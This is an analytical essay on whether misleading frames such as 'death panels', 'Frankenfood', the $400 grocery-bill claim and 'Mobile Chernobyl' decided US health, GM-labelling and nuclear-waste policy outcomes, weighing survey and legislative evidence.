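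The belief outlived the provision by many years. *What "Death Panels" Can Teach Us About Health Misinformation* (Altman, 2024) reports surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 41% of the public believed in 2010 that the Act contained death panels. The figure was 41% again in 2014, 38% in 2019 and 8% in 2023, when 70% said they weren't sure. Altman connects the fall to the Act's growing popularity and Obama's departure from office. Because so many people were unsure, some of the fall may also reflect a change in how the pollsters asked the question.

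These numbers may overstate how many people accepted Palin's version. In 2012, Kaiser asked whether the Act let a government panel make decisions about end-of-life care for Medicare patients, and 36% said it did, according to Nyhan and colleagues. A respondent could have said yes while picturing a committee that sets payment rates.

### Why opinion of the law hardly moved

In the CNN poll, Nyhan found that 20% of people who believed the charge supported Obama's plan, compared with 72% of those who rejected it. But people who already disliked the plan were more willing to believe bad things about it, so the gap does not show how many people changed their minds because of the charge. Overall support did not appear to change during the weeks when the charge was most prominent.

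If the summer's slogans had changed how people thought about health reform, the words they used to explain their views should have changed too. Daniel Hopkins looked for such a change in *Framing and Health Care Reform* (The Monkey Cage, 2012). He examined four Pew and Kaiser surveys from between July 2009 and October 2010 that asked people to explain their views in their own words, and identified which common words were most typical of supporters and which of opponents.

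The charge did little to change the reasons people gave. "Cost" was always the second or third most typical word among opponents. "Tax" ranked ninth in July 2009, before Palin's post, and tenth in October 2010. Supporters talked throughout about help, access and children. Hopkins concluded that both sides had largely settled on their reasons before anyone had heard of death panels.

Hopkins's 2018 article, *The Exaggerated Life of Death Panels*, tested this more formally. According to The Incidental Economist's *Talking about Obamacare*, he collected 1,488 press releases about health reform that senators issued in 2009 and 2010, and answers from about 30,000 people in Kaiser's surveys. Software identified groups of words that often appeared together, such as "access", "affordable" and "universal", and Hopkins treated each group as a frame. This let him check whether the public began using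 a frame more after senators did. The senators' frames rose and fell quickly, but the public's arguments shifted only gradually.

He did find that opponents were more likely to use words such as "pay" and "cost" after Republicans had used them in statements, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act*. Rhetoric seems to have affected how people justified their position more than which position they took. Kriner and Reeves, in *Responsive Partisanship*, attribute slightly more influence to politicians. They found that changes in support for reform were modest but tended to follow what party leaders were saying.

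Hopkins's evidence has limits. Someone who feared a death panel might well have told an interviewer that they did not want the government to "run" or "control" health care, since opponents often used both words. The stability of people's reasons also doesn't show that they were independent of political rhetoric, because Republicans had been warning about taxes and big government for decades before 2009. Haselswerdt (2023), reviewing Hopkins's later book, objects that it studies opinion of the law as a whole, which has little to do with opinion of its individual policies. Hopkins himself notes that in 2010, 62% of adults wanted to expand Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, although the law that did so was unpopular.

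That last objection matters a great deal for section 1233, because Hopkins did not set out to explain why a committee deleted one clause. He shows that the charge probably did not decide how Americans felt about health reform.

The charge could get the counselling payment dropped without visibly changing public support for reform, because dropping the payment required much less persuasion. Suppose 26% of the public believed the charge and one in ten of those people went from supporting reform to opposing it. Support would fall by less than three points, which could easily be within an ordinary poll's margin of error. But legislators were facing furious constituents. Town hall protests made up nearly a quarter of news coverage of health care that August, according to the Pew Research Center's *Six Things to Know About Health Care Coverage*. Democrats would not abandon their main legislative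 goal over the protests, but the counselling payment was a small part of the bill, and dropping it was an easy way to avoid blame.

Pew searched about 60 news outlets from June 2009 to March 2010 and found some 2,500 references to death panels, almost all of them after Palin's post. It found about 8,800 uses of phrases about government-run health care or a government takeover. This more general argument from opponents reached more people, and it matched the reasons that Hopkins found in the surveys.

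### Would the provision have failed anyway?

The usual alternative explanations for the deletion, opposition from doctors, industry or the public, are weak. The American Medical Association supported the bill, its president publicly defended the counselling payment, and no industry stood to lose much from it. In a 2011 survey that Piemonte and Hermer cite, 86% said health insurance should cover discussions of end-of-life options. Two similar measures that escaped the charge became law. One was the 2008 law on first checkups, and the other was a provision of the Affordable Care Act itself that ordered a trial of offering Medicare patients hospice care alongside treatment meant to cure them.

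Piemonte and Hermer accept that the rhetoric was a major reason Section 1233 failed, but they think its drafting made it easier to attack. A doctor required to cover a list of topics might listen less to the patient. The section would also have added measures to a programme that collects data on the quality of doctors' work, including one on "the creation and adherence to orders for life-sustaining treatment". Critics worried that a doctor would score well if patients agreed to limit their treatment and badly if they later changed their minds. The text gave fair grounds for raising that concern, although the measures did not appear to affect doctors' pay.

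McCaughey said she did not object to paying doctors for these conversations, only to the government prescribing them and penalising doctors when patients changed their minds. If that was her real concern, a better draft might have satisfied her.

Clearer drafting would have made section 1233 a better law and easier to defend, but probably would not have saved it in August 2009. The House's amended version made the list of topics optional, removed the reporting measures and stated that nobody had to sign a directive or accept limits on their care. The Senate still refused to consider it. The 2010 regulation had none of section 1233's reporting measures either, and the White House withdrew it within days. Clear wording had also failed to prevent a misleading claim in 1994, when McCaughey wrote that President Clinton's health bill would prevent people from going outside the system to buy basic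 coverage they thought was better. The bill stated that nothing in it prohibited an individual from purchasing any health care services.

The more serious point in the critics' favour is that the administration was selling health reform partly as a way to control costs, and more than a quarter of Medicare spending goes on patients in their last year of life. Obama himself had linked costs to end-of-life care in an interview published in May 2009. He said that the chronically ill and people near the end of life might account for 80% of the total health care bill, and that the country would need guidance from "some independent group", though its advice would not be binding. Perry, who supported section 1233, called its loss a missed opportunity partly because it might have reduced spending on unwanted treatment.

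Section 1233 did not mention costs or favour any choice a patient might make. But a reasonable person could still wonder why a bill meant to save money would pay doctors to talk about hospice. The columnist Eugene Robinson, whom Piemonte and Hermer quote, wrote that citizens were "not delusional" to connect the two. Grassley made this argument more carefully in December 2009, when he said people were concerned that the purpose was to save money. That frame was fair because it raised a real question about motive without inventing a power the bill did not contain.

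The suspicion about costs helps explain why people believed the charge, but not why the provision was dropped when it was. Obama's interview appeared in May, and the Senate committee dropped the provision in August, after four weeks of claims about compulsory counselling and euthanasia. Grassley said at the time that people could misinterpret it. Nobody can rule out that he would have demanded the deletion anyway as a condition of continuing to negotiate. But the evidence for an override is strong here, and the White House's retreat in 2011, when there was no bill to bargain over, strengthens it.

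### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

After section 1233 was dropped, opponents applied the phrase "death panel" to another part of the Act, the Independent Payment Advisory Board. California Healthline's *The Afterlife of 'Death Panels' Still Haunts Health Reform* (2011) discussed the connection two years after the original claim. The 15-member board was to propose savings if forecasts showed Medicare spending growing faster than a set target. Those savings would take effect unless Congress replaced or blocked them.

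The phrase "death panel" fit the board better than it fit a conversation with a doctor, because the board was a panel meant to limit spending. But it would have had no say over any individual's treatment, and the Act barred it from proposing to ration care or cut benefits. Critics could still reasonably argue that lower payments would lead some doctors to stop seeing Medicare patients, or that elected politicians should make spending decisions themselves.

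At a Florida town hall in 2017, a local Republican official said that the Act sent everyone over 74 before "what is effectively a death panel". Congressman Gus Bilirakis told the audience that the official was referring to the payment board, and later insisted to CNN that "the board exists". The law provided for the board, but no president had ever appointed a member.

In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board, with many Democrats in favour, and Congress repealed it in a budget law the following February. The phrase "death panel" probably made the board harder to defend, but there is much less reason to call this an override. Hospitals, doctors and drug companies had lobbied against the board because they expected it to cut their payments, and members of both parties disliked giving up control over Medicare. Medicare spending had also grown slowly enough that forecasts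 never exceeded the target, so the board's supporters lost very little when it was abolished.

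## Did the fight over labels for genetically modified food turn on the wrong question?

The fight was largely about the wrong question. Many campaigners for labels implied that genetically modified (GM) food was dangerous, and their opponents warned that labels would cost families hundreds of dollars a year. The evidence supports neither claim well, and neither addresses the best argument for labels, that people may want to know how their food was produced even if it is safe to eat. The "death panel" charge came from one side, but here both sides used misleading frames, and voters in several states had to choose between them.

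### The method or the plant

Genetic engineers change a plant's DNA directly in the laboratory. Conventional breeders cross plants and select the best offspring, but they also use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones. The technical question is whether the risk of a new crop depends on the method or on the plant it produces.

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a National Academies report by 20 experts who reviewed almost 900 publications, concluded that regulators should judge the plant itself rather than the method used to make it. For example, a gene-editing tool can slightly alter a protein so that a crop survives a herbicide. A breeder can get the same alteration by exposing thousands of plants to radiation and reading their DNA to find one that has it. The two crops would appear to carry similar risks, but most regulators would classify only the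 first as genetically engineered.

The committee found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than their conventional counterparts. It drew on feeding experiments, chemical comparisons and long-term records of livestock health. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they eat little of it. Cancer rates had generally changed in similar ways in both regions, and autism diagnoses had risen in both the US and Britain.

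This does not prove safety. Many feeding experiments used too few animals to detect small differences, and the committee had no long-term, case-controlled studies of people. It acknowledged that any new food might have subtle effects that careful scrutiny would miss.

Some of the report's findings on farming also supported the critics. In many places weeds have evolved resistance to glyphosate, the weedkiller that most herbicide-resistant GM crops tolerate, and expert bodies disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The committee also saw no sign in national data that US yields of maize, soybeans and cotton had risen any faster since farmers adopted GM varieties, though supporters often say the world needs GM crops to feed itself.

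The National Academies committee concluded that protecting public health did not justify mandatory labels. It added that the issue also involves value choices that technical assessments cannot settle. The committee cited an older report's warning that a purely technical risk assessment could be one that "accurately answered the wrong questions".

### Four referendums, one state law and a federal one

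Between 2012 and 2014, four states voted on labels, starting with California. Its Proposition 37, voted on in November 2012, would have required labels on many GM foods and stopped companies from marketing them as "natural". A September poll found 61% of voters in favour and 25% against. By late October the same pollsters found 44% in favour and 42% against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz*. By then opponents, including Monsanto, Coca-Cola and Nestlé, had raised $41 million, compared with $6.7 million for supporters, mostly organic growers, retailers and consumer groups. The measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6% (UC Law SF, 2012).

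The polls may exaggerate the advertising's effect. In Pepperdine University's polls, support fell from 67% in mid-September to 39% at the end of October, according to Truthout's *Support for California GMO Labeling Proposal Drops Following Industry-Funded Ad Blitz* (2012). The yes vote a week later was almost ten points above that 39%. Undecided voters account for some of the gap, and supporters had planned to start their own television campaign in late October, which may have won some people back.

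Washington's Initiative 522 followed a similar course in 2013, leading by 66% to 21% in a September poll and losing by 51% to 49% after another expensive campaign. A court later fined the Grocery Manufacturers Association, the largest donor against it, $18 million for hiding which companies had supplied the money. In 2014 a measure in Oregon lost by 837 votes out of 1.5 million, and one in Colorado lost by almost two to one.

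Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014. From July 1, 2016, food companies had to print a statement that a product was made, or partly made, using genetic engineering. Later that month a federal law overrode it. Food companies had asked Congress to prevent states from setting different rules, and the national standard suited them better in several ways. It let them choose between printed text, a symbol and a digital link such as a QR code. The Agriculture Department's rules, which became mandatory in 2022, required the word "bioengineered" instead of the more familiar "GMO" or "genetically engineered", and exempted highly refined ingredients if tests could not detect modified DNA in them.

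Retailers and campaign groups sued the Department of Agriculture in 2020. In *Natural Grocers v. Brooke Rollins* (2025), Judge Daniel Collins wrote for a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the department was wrong to treat undetectable material as absent. The panel also ordered an end to the rules that let companies rely on a QR code or text message. Congress had told the department to study whether shoppers could use digital links. The department concluded that they could not do so adequately under ordinary shopping conditions, but kept the option. The panel upheld the word "bioengineered" as a reasonable choice.

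In August 2026 a district judge ruled that the invalid provisions will end on January 1, 2028, and refused the government's request for an extra year on digital disclosure. Begley and Schultz (2026) report in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* that the USDA planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food that summer and new rules on digital disclosure in spring 2027.

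Zimmerman (2026) writes in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* that products made with refined corn oil or sugar can no longer be exempt from labeling, but that may be too strong. Eichenberger of the National Agricultural Law Center explains that the Ninth Circuit left the department free to decide how much modified material a food must contain before it needs a label, so a new exemption could replace the old one.

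The dispute over refined food again raises the question of whether labels should describe the product or the method used to make it. Sugar from a GM beet is chemically the same as sugar from any other beet, so if only the product matters, there is nothing to disclose. But if shoppers want to know how farmers grew the beet, exempting sugar defeats the purpose of the label.

### "Frankenfood"

Paul Lewis, an English professor, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to The New York Times, soon after the Food and Drug Administration had decided to treat most GM food like any other food. A reasonable listener would take the word to mean that scientists have made something unnatural and dangerous. Whether GM food is unnatural is partly a matter of values, but its safety is a factual question. The word is misleading about safety because the evidence indicates that the GM foods on sale are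 no more dangerous than other food.

A correction might not change many minds. In a survey that Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin published in 2016, 64% of Americans opposed genetic modification of food, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how large the benefits or how small the risks. These "absolutist" opponents also felt more disgust at the thought of eating GM food than other people did. If they meant what they said, safety studies would not change their position.

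But agreeing with a statement in a survey requires no sacrifice. Most American diets contain GM ingredients, and few of the people who say they would ban them no matter what go to much trouble to avoid them. Some respondents may have chosen the absolute answer to show how much they disliked GM food.

Three years later the same researchers, with Philip Fernbach, Nicholas Light and others, published *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019). They asked people how well they understood GM food and tested them on general science, including five items on genetics, such as whether all plants and animals have DNA. The more extreme people's opposition was, the lower they scored on the test and the higher they rated their own understanding. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

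This result helps explain why "Frankenfood" has lasted, since people who believe they already understand an issue are unlikely to look for a correction. Robinson (2019), in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, complained on the campaign site GMWatch that the survey portrayed opponents as ignorant extremists. The complaint is partly fair, because a test of general science does not measure what somebody knows about seed patents or weedkillers, which are the reasons some people give for opposing GM crops. The result also concerns the most extreme opponents, whereas large majorities supported labels.

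### The $400 grocery bill

Opponents of Proposition 37 warned that it would raise a typical family's grocery bill by up to $400 a year. The figure came from a 2012 report that the campaign against the measure had commissioned from Northbridge Environmental Management Consultants.

Very little of the $400 was for printing labels. Northbridge assumed that companies would avoid the label by replacing GM ingredients with conventional or organic ones, which cost more. It estimated that this would add $4.5 billion to $5.2 billion a year to Californians' food bills, or about $350 to $400 per household. Opponents of later measures in other states used similar estimates.

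There was some reason to assume that labels would lead companies to drop GM ingredients. After the European Union introduced compulsory labels in the late 1990s, most European supermarkets and manufacturers removed GM ingredients from their products. But Europeans had just been through the mad cow disease scandal, and campaigners were putting heavy pressure on supermarkets. The nearest American test came in 2016, when Vermont's labeling law was about to take effect. General Mills, Campbell and several other large companies announced that they would print the label on products across the country, but they kept the GM ingredients.

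In 2014 a consultancy working for Consumers Union, which favoured labels, put the median cost at $2.30 per person per year, or about $9 for a family of four. The gap between $9 and $400 comes almost entirely from different assumptions about whether companies would accept the label or change their recipes.

The $400 claim therefore described one possible response by food companies, but the campaign presented it as a consequence of the measure. Its spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that Proposition 37 would raise food prices, without mentioning what companies would have to do first. Under the test for forecasts, the claim was misleading because it conveyed much more certainty than the evidence allowed.

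The claim also concerned something voters cared about. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk studied California voters before the election. His *Prop 37 Appears to Be Losing Support* (2012) reports that support was sensitive to the expected cost of the label, and that people reacted much more to negative advertisements than to positive ones. However, the cost had to fall on the voters themselves. In the September poll, a majority still backed the measure after hearing what it might cost the state to regulate, according to East County Magazine's *Poll Finds Ballot Measure to Require Labeling of Genetically Modified Foods* (2012).

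### The "right to know"

Supporters' main slogan, the "right to know", was less alarming than "Frankenfood". In the Environmental Working Group's *California Voters Heavily Favor GE Food Labeling Initiative, Poll Shows* (2012), the group's president said that Californians believe it is "their right to know what's in the food they buy". The Center for Food Safety, one of the groups that sued the Agriculture Department, used the phrase in the headline of a press release, *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026).

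The misleading part of the slogan is "what's in the food", not the claim to a right. The phrase suggests that GM food contains an ingredient that other food does not. That is true of some foods, such as maize with an added protein that kills insects, but not of refined sugar from GM crops. A slogan about the right to know how food was made would have been accurate in both cases.

Surveys suggest that many people do think of genes as an additive. In Lusk's January 2015 food survey at Oklahoma State University, 82% of respondents supported mandatory labels for GM food, and 80% supported mandatory labels for food containing DNA, which is in almost everything people eat. In a later survey by Brandon McFadden and Lusk, about a third of respondents thought that vegetables did not contain DNA.

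The DNA result shows that people will endorse a label for almost anything that sounds technical, so 80% support for GM labels in a poll is weak evidence of how much they want one. In a 2013 survey by William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University, only 7% of people mentioned genetic modification when asked what information they would like added to food labels, but 73% said yes when asked directly whether GM food should carry a label. The preference is widespread but, for most people, not strong. Some people do hold it strongly, and their reasons may be coherent, so commentators went too far when they used the DNA result to ridicule the whole demand for labels.

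### Did the labels frighten anyone?

Many scientific organisations opposed mandatory labels because they expected shoppers to read them as warnings. On this view, the label would itself be a misleading frame.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) tested this with 7,871 survey responses from before and after labels appeared in Vermont. It compared the change in attitudes there with the change in the rest of the country, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most hostile to GM food.

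| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The average gap across surveys was 0.28 points smaller after the labels appeared than before. Kolodinsky and Lusk's best-known figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a model that also adjusts for earlier trends in each place. Opposition in Vermont had been rising, and the model's estimate relies on the assumption that it would have kept rising without labels, which doubles the estimated effect to 0.59 points.

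The 19% figure deserves little weight. Much of the change comes from unusually negative survey results in March 2016 and unusually favorable ones that November. By March 2017 the gap between the two groups was almost exactly what it had been three years earlier. The groups also answered different questions. Interviewers asked Vermonters by phone whether they supported or opposed GMOs in the food supply, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were that GM food was a health hazard. The method cancels out a constant difference between the two questions, but not a change in how people answered one of them.

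The study is much better evidence against the fear that labels cause alarm. If Vermont's labels had worked as warnings, opposition to genetically engineered food should have risen, but it did not. In Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018), Kolodinsky said that "simple disclosure labels will not scare consumers away". The surveys measured attitudes rather than purchases, but they do not support the prediction made by opponents of labeling.

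### Labels without harm

The best case for labels is that shoppers may care how their food was produced even if it poses no danger. American law already requires some labels about how food was made or where it came from. Irradiated food has to carry a symbol, although regulators consider it safe, and shops have to state the country of origin of fish and many vegetables. Someone might want to avoid GM crops for religious reasons, because they dislike the companies that sell the seed, or because they prefer older ways of farming. None of these reasons depends on a scientific mistake, and the National Academies' findings on health do not address them.

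One objection is that shoppers who care can already buy food with an organic or "non-GMO" label, which companies print voluntarily. These labels work reasonably well for people committed to avoiding genetically modified food, but those shoppers have to pay for the certification, and everyone else learns nothing about the unlabeled products.

A more serious objection is that the label is a poor guide to most of the things people say they care about. A shopper worried about weedkillers wouldn't find it on a conventionally bred crop that tolerates the same weedkiller as a genetically modified one. Yet it would appear on an apple modified only to stop it turning brown. A label designed around shoppers' concerns might name the trait or the chemicals the farmer used.

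Legal precedent may have discouraged supporters of labels from relying on consumer choice alone. In 1996 a federal appeals court blocked an earlier Vermont labeling law, for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because it considered consumer curiosity too weak a reason to force companies to disclose information. Vermont's legislators therefore had good reason to list public health among the purposes of their 2014 law, whatever they thought of the evidence.

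### How much did the frames decide?

Proposition 37 is the best candidate for an override. It would have passed if about 1.4% of California's voters had switched sides. The opponents' cost claim was misleading and probably prominent enough to change that many votes, and Lusk's study suggests that voters were receptive to it.

But several other things could have moved 1.4% of voters. Opponents had about six times as much money as supporters. Support for ballot measures often falls during a campaign, even without a misleading claim. Some criticisms of the proposal were also fair, such as the complaint that it exempted restaurant meals and alcohol. In a vote this close, almost any influence might have been decisive, so it is impossible to single out the $400 figure. The evidence for an override is weaker here than for end-of-life counselling, where legislators cited the risk of misinterpretation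 when they dropped the provision.

The frame also did not clearly override the technical merits. If the measure was meant to protect health, the merits were against it. Fear of GM food, another misleading frame, had probably produced some of the measure's early support, and the two frames may have partly cancelled each other out.

Frames explain even less of the federal law. Voters had rejected labels in all four recent referendums, but Congress acted because Vermont's rules had taken effect and large companies wanted one national standard. Lobbying and the Agriculture Department's reading of the statute produced the details that weakened the label, such as the QR codes and the exemption for refined food.

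The arguments about danger and cost harmed the quality of the debate more than its outcome. They left little room to discuss which facts about farming shoppers want and what it would cost to provide them. American food companies must now disclose that a crop is bioengineered, but not what the modification does.

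## Was nuclear waste siting in the United States derailed by a frame or by distrust?

Distrust explains the failure to build a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, better than any slogan does. But distrust would not have been enough if Nevada had been unable to fight the federal government for decades. Opponents of the repository had two well-known slogans. "Mobile Chernobyl" misled people about the danger of moving the waste, while "Screw Nevada" was a rude but mostly fair description of how Congress chose the site.

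The stockpile of spent fuel that Yucca Mountain was meant to hold is still growing. American power companies hold more than 99,000 tons at 75 sites in 33 states and add about 2,000 tons a year, according to a House committee memo in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). About a quarter of those sites no longer have a working reactor.

### A million years under a mountain

Spent fuel consists of solid ceramic pellets in metal tubes, and parts of it stay hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most experts want to bury it in deep, stable rock behind several barriers. At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy planned to put the fuel in corrosion-resistant containers in tunnels about 300 metres below the surface and roughly as far above the water table. For the fuel to harm anyone, water would have to seep down to the containers, corrode them, dissolve some of the fuel and carry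 it to a well.

The Environmental Protection Agency limited the radiation dose to a hypothetical person living about 18 kilometres from the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain and drinking two litres of local well water a day. Its 2001 rule allowed 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. An average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. A federal appeals court rejected the 10,000-year period in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had advised that doses might peak much later. The 2008 rule kept the original limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then up to a million years.

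Nobody can test a forecast like that directly, so engineers put measured rates of corrosion and water flow into a computer model, run it many times with different assumptions, and compare the average dose with the limit. The Department of Energy calculated a peak dose of about 2 millirem a year. Nevada's experts disputed the model. The design also called for thousands of titanium shields to be installed about a century after the first waste arrived, and the experts doubted that a future government would install them.

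The department submitted an 8,600-page application for a construction licence in June 2008, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Report gives Yucca positive review, stops short of full endorsement*. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished their review in January 2015 with the last volumes of its *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2015). According to Nuclear Engineering International, they concluded that the design had the required multiple barriers and met the limits for protecting individuals and groundwater.

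The staff nevertheless did not recommend construction. The NRC's findings were favourable except that the Department of Energy did not own all the land and lacked the water rights. POWER Magazine adds that a supplement to the environmental impact statement was unfinished. The water rights were missing partly because of the political fight, since Nevada had refused to grant them.

Supporters of the project overstated these findings. Representative John Shimkus said that waste under the mountain would be "safe and secure for at least a million years", according to ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Vol. 7 No. 39*. The staff had made the weaker claim that there was reasonable assurance the application met the regulations, and administrative judges had not yet ruled on nearly 300 objections to it.

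### How Nevada became the only candidate

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 promised that the Department of Energy would study and compare several sites before the president chose one. The department would then find a second site, which most people expected to be in the East. A state could veto its selection, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override the veto.

In 1986 the department announced Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County in Texas, and Hanford in Washington State as the three finalists for the first repository. In its own formal comparison of five sites, the department had ranked Yucca Mountain first and Hanford last, so including Hanford was hard to explain. The department also suspended its search in the East, where the prospect of a repository had caused an uproar.

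Congress abandoned the comparison in December 1987 and amended the Act to make Yucca Mountain the only site the department could study. Nevadans soon called the amendment the "Screw Nevada bill". Nevada had four members of Congress, while Texas had 29 and Washington State had ten. The Speaker of the House was from Texas, and the majority leader was from Washington State.

A reasonable listener would take "Screw Nevada" to mean that Congress dropped a promised comparison and gave the waste to the state least able to resist. The text of the amendment supports the first claim, and the balance of power in Congress makes the second plausible. But supporters of the amendment also had other reasons, because studying each site was going to cost roughly $1 billion and Yucca Mountain had ranked first. The slogan would therefore mislead anyone who took it to mean that Congress had no technical case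 for the site.

But correcting that mistake would not remove the grievance. People can accept a bad result more easily if they accept how it was reached. *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) found that people would accept even a lottery for siting nuclear waste, as long as it chose among efficient options. Nevada was chosen without a lottery or a completed comparison of sites.

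### What people pictured, and whom they trusted

The best evidence on public feeling at the time comes from *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991). The researchers surveyed 3,334 people in four samples, one national and one each from Nevada, Southern California and Phoenix. Before asking for opinions, interviewers asked for the first thoughts or images that came to mind at the idea of an underground nuclear waste repository. Respondents gave exactly 10,000 images, which the researchers sorted into 92 groups. The table shows some of these groups and the single response "safe".

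| Image | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Dangerous or toxic | 1,683 |
| Death or sickness | 783 |
| Environmental damage | 692 |
| Bad or negative | 681 |
| Scary | 401 |
| Not near me | 273 |
| "Safe" | 37 |

Over 56% of the images fell into the two broadest negative categories. Hardly anyone mentioned electricity or other benefits. The results were similar across gender, age, education and political views. In Nevada, more than 90% of those who rated their first image very negative said they would vote against the repository, while more than half of those with a positive first image said they would vote for it.

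These images suggest that campaigners did not need to invent a frightening frame, because most people already had one. Slovic and colleagues trace it to the atomic bomb and to older stories about mysterious rays. But the correlation with voting does not show that the images caused the opposition, because someone who opposes a repository for other reasons will probably also describe it in negative words. And since people in Phoenix pictured much the same things as people in Nevada, the images cannot explain why Nevada in particular fought so hard.

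Survey respondents also expressed distrust and a sense of unfairness. Nationally, 68% disagreed that the Department of Energy could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly and fully, and 76% said that a state producing no high-level waste should not have to host a repository. Nevada had no nuclear power plants. The share of Nevadans who said they would vote against Yucca Mountain rose from 69% in 1989 to 80% by March 1991. Over the same period, their trust in the department and the NRC fell, while their trust in the governor, who was fighting the project, rose.

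Some of this distrust was well founded. The Department of Energy ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, and it expected to spend more than $150 billion cleaning up contamination from decades of leaks there. It had also promised a fair comparison of sites only a few years earlier. Fear of radiation might make people distrust whoever handles it, so the surveys cannot fully separate fear from distrust. Nevada's state government, which opposed the repository, paid for much of this research, although Slovic and colleagues say that more than a dozen surveys gave the same negative picture.

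They argued that the department could not quickly win back trust by reorganising itself or showing visitors how safe the work was. It takes many years without a leak to prove that something is safe, and a single leak disproves it. They advised postponing the repository and storing the fuel in dry casks at the power plants, which is almost exactly what the country has done, though it never formally chose to.

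### "Mobile Chernobyl"

Antinuclear campaigners popularised the phrase "Mobile Chernobyl" in the mid-1990s, when Congress was considering bills to send spent fuel to a temporary storage site near Yucca Mountain. A reasonable listener would conclude that a train or truck crash could cause a disaster like the one at Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986.

An accident involving a cask of spent nuclear fuel could not become another Chernobyl. Chernobyl's reactor was running when a power surge blew it apart, and its graphite core burned for about ten days, spreading radioactive material across Europe. Spent fuel in a transport cask is not undergoing a chain reaction, has normally cooled for years, and is not surrounded by tonnes of graphite that could burn. A very bad accident might still breach a cask and contaminate the surrounding area. In its 2002 environmental impact statement,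 the Department of Energy estimated that the worst reasonably foreseeable rail accident in a city would eventually cause about five cancer deaths. For Chernobyl, a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation.

The department had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but tests and accident records also suggest that casks are hard to break. In the late 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories crashed trucks carrying casks into a concrete wall at up to 84 miles an hour and drove a locomotive into another cask at 81. The casks were damaged but stayed essentially intact. In 1971, a truck carrying spent fuel crashed in Tennessee. The crash killed the driver and threw the cask off its trailer, but no radioactive material escaped. The United States has shipped spent fuel thousands of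 times without an accident that released harmful amounts of radiation.

Critics of the shipments had some reasonable points. The casks in the Sandia crashes were old designs, and regulators rely heavily on scale models and computer analysis to approve newer ones. Emptying 75 sites would also take many more journeys than the country has ever attempted. In 2006 a National Academies committee found no fundamental technical barrier to safe transport, but wanted more research on long, very hot fires and an independent examination of the risk of sabotage. A slogan warning that the shipments could cause a serious local leak would have been fair.

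It is unclear how many people believed the false part. In the 1989 surveys, 72% of respondents nationally agreed that accidents "will occur" while the waste was on the road or railway. They were probably right, since thousands of journeys would include some crashes. The question did not cover whether they expected a cask to break open, let alone a second Chernobyl.

A correction would probably have changed few minds in Nevada. People there had other reasons to object, and 74% said the state should keep fighting even if that meant turning down federal benefits. A correction might have mattered more to people along the routes in other states, because transporting the waste was the only part of the plan that affected them.

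The slogan "Mobile Chernobyl" came closest to affecting the law in 2000, when Congress passed a bill to speed up nuclear waste shipments, President Clinton vetoed it, and the Senate fell just short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. The slogan may have helped persuade a few senators not to override. But Clinton said he objected to the bill because it limited the EPA's power to set radiation standards.

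Two years later, President George W. Bush approved Yucca Mountain and Nevada's governor vetoed the decision. Nevada campaigned in other states, warning residents that the waste would pass near their homes, but Congress overrode the veto by 306 to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate. By then the slogan was well known and had the audience it suited best, yet it did not prevent the override. It also cannot explain the opposition in Nevada, which had reached 80% before the phrase became common.

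### Why the project stopped

Nevada's influence grew after that defeat. One of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader in 2007 and used the position to cut the project's budget. Nevada had also become a swing state in presidential elections, and Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to end the project.

In March 2010 the Department of Energy asked to withdraw its licence application for Yucca Mountain. It argued that the site was not a workable option, but did not claim that it was unsafe. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2011 that the department had acted for policy reasons, not technical ones. Congress stopped funding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licence review, which resumed only after a federal court ordered the commission in 2013 to spend the money it had left.

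The technical merits therefore did not decide the fate of Yucca Mountain, but there is little sign that a frame did either, so the case meets only half of the definition of an override. Most members of Congress were never persuaded that the project was a bad idea. As late as 2018, the House voted 340 to 72 for a bill to restart it. The Senate did not take up the bill, and in 2020 President Trump, whose administration had asked for money to resume licensing, announced that he would respect Nevada's wishes. Nevada's determined opposition, a well-placed senator and a few valuable electoral votes are enough to explain the outcome.

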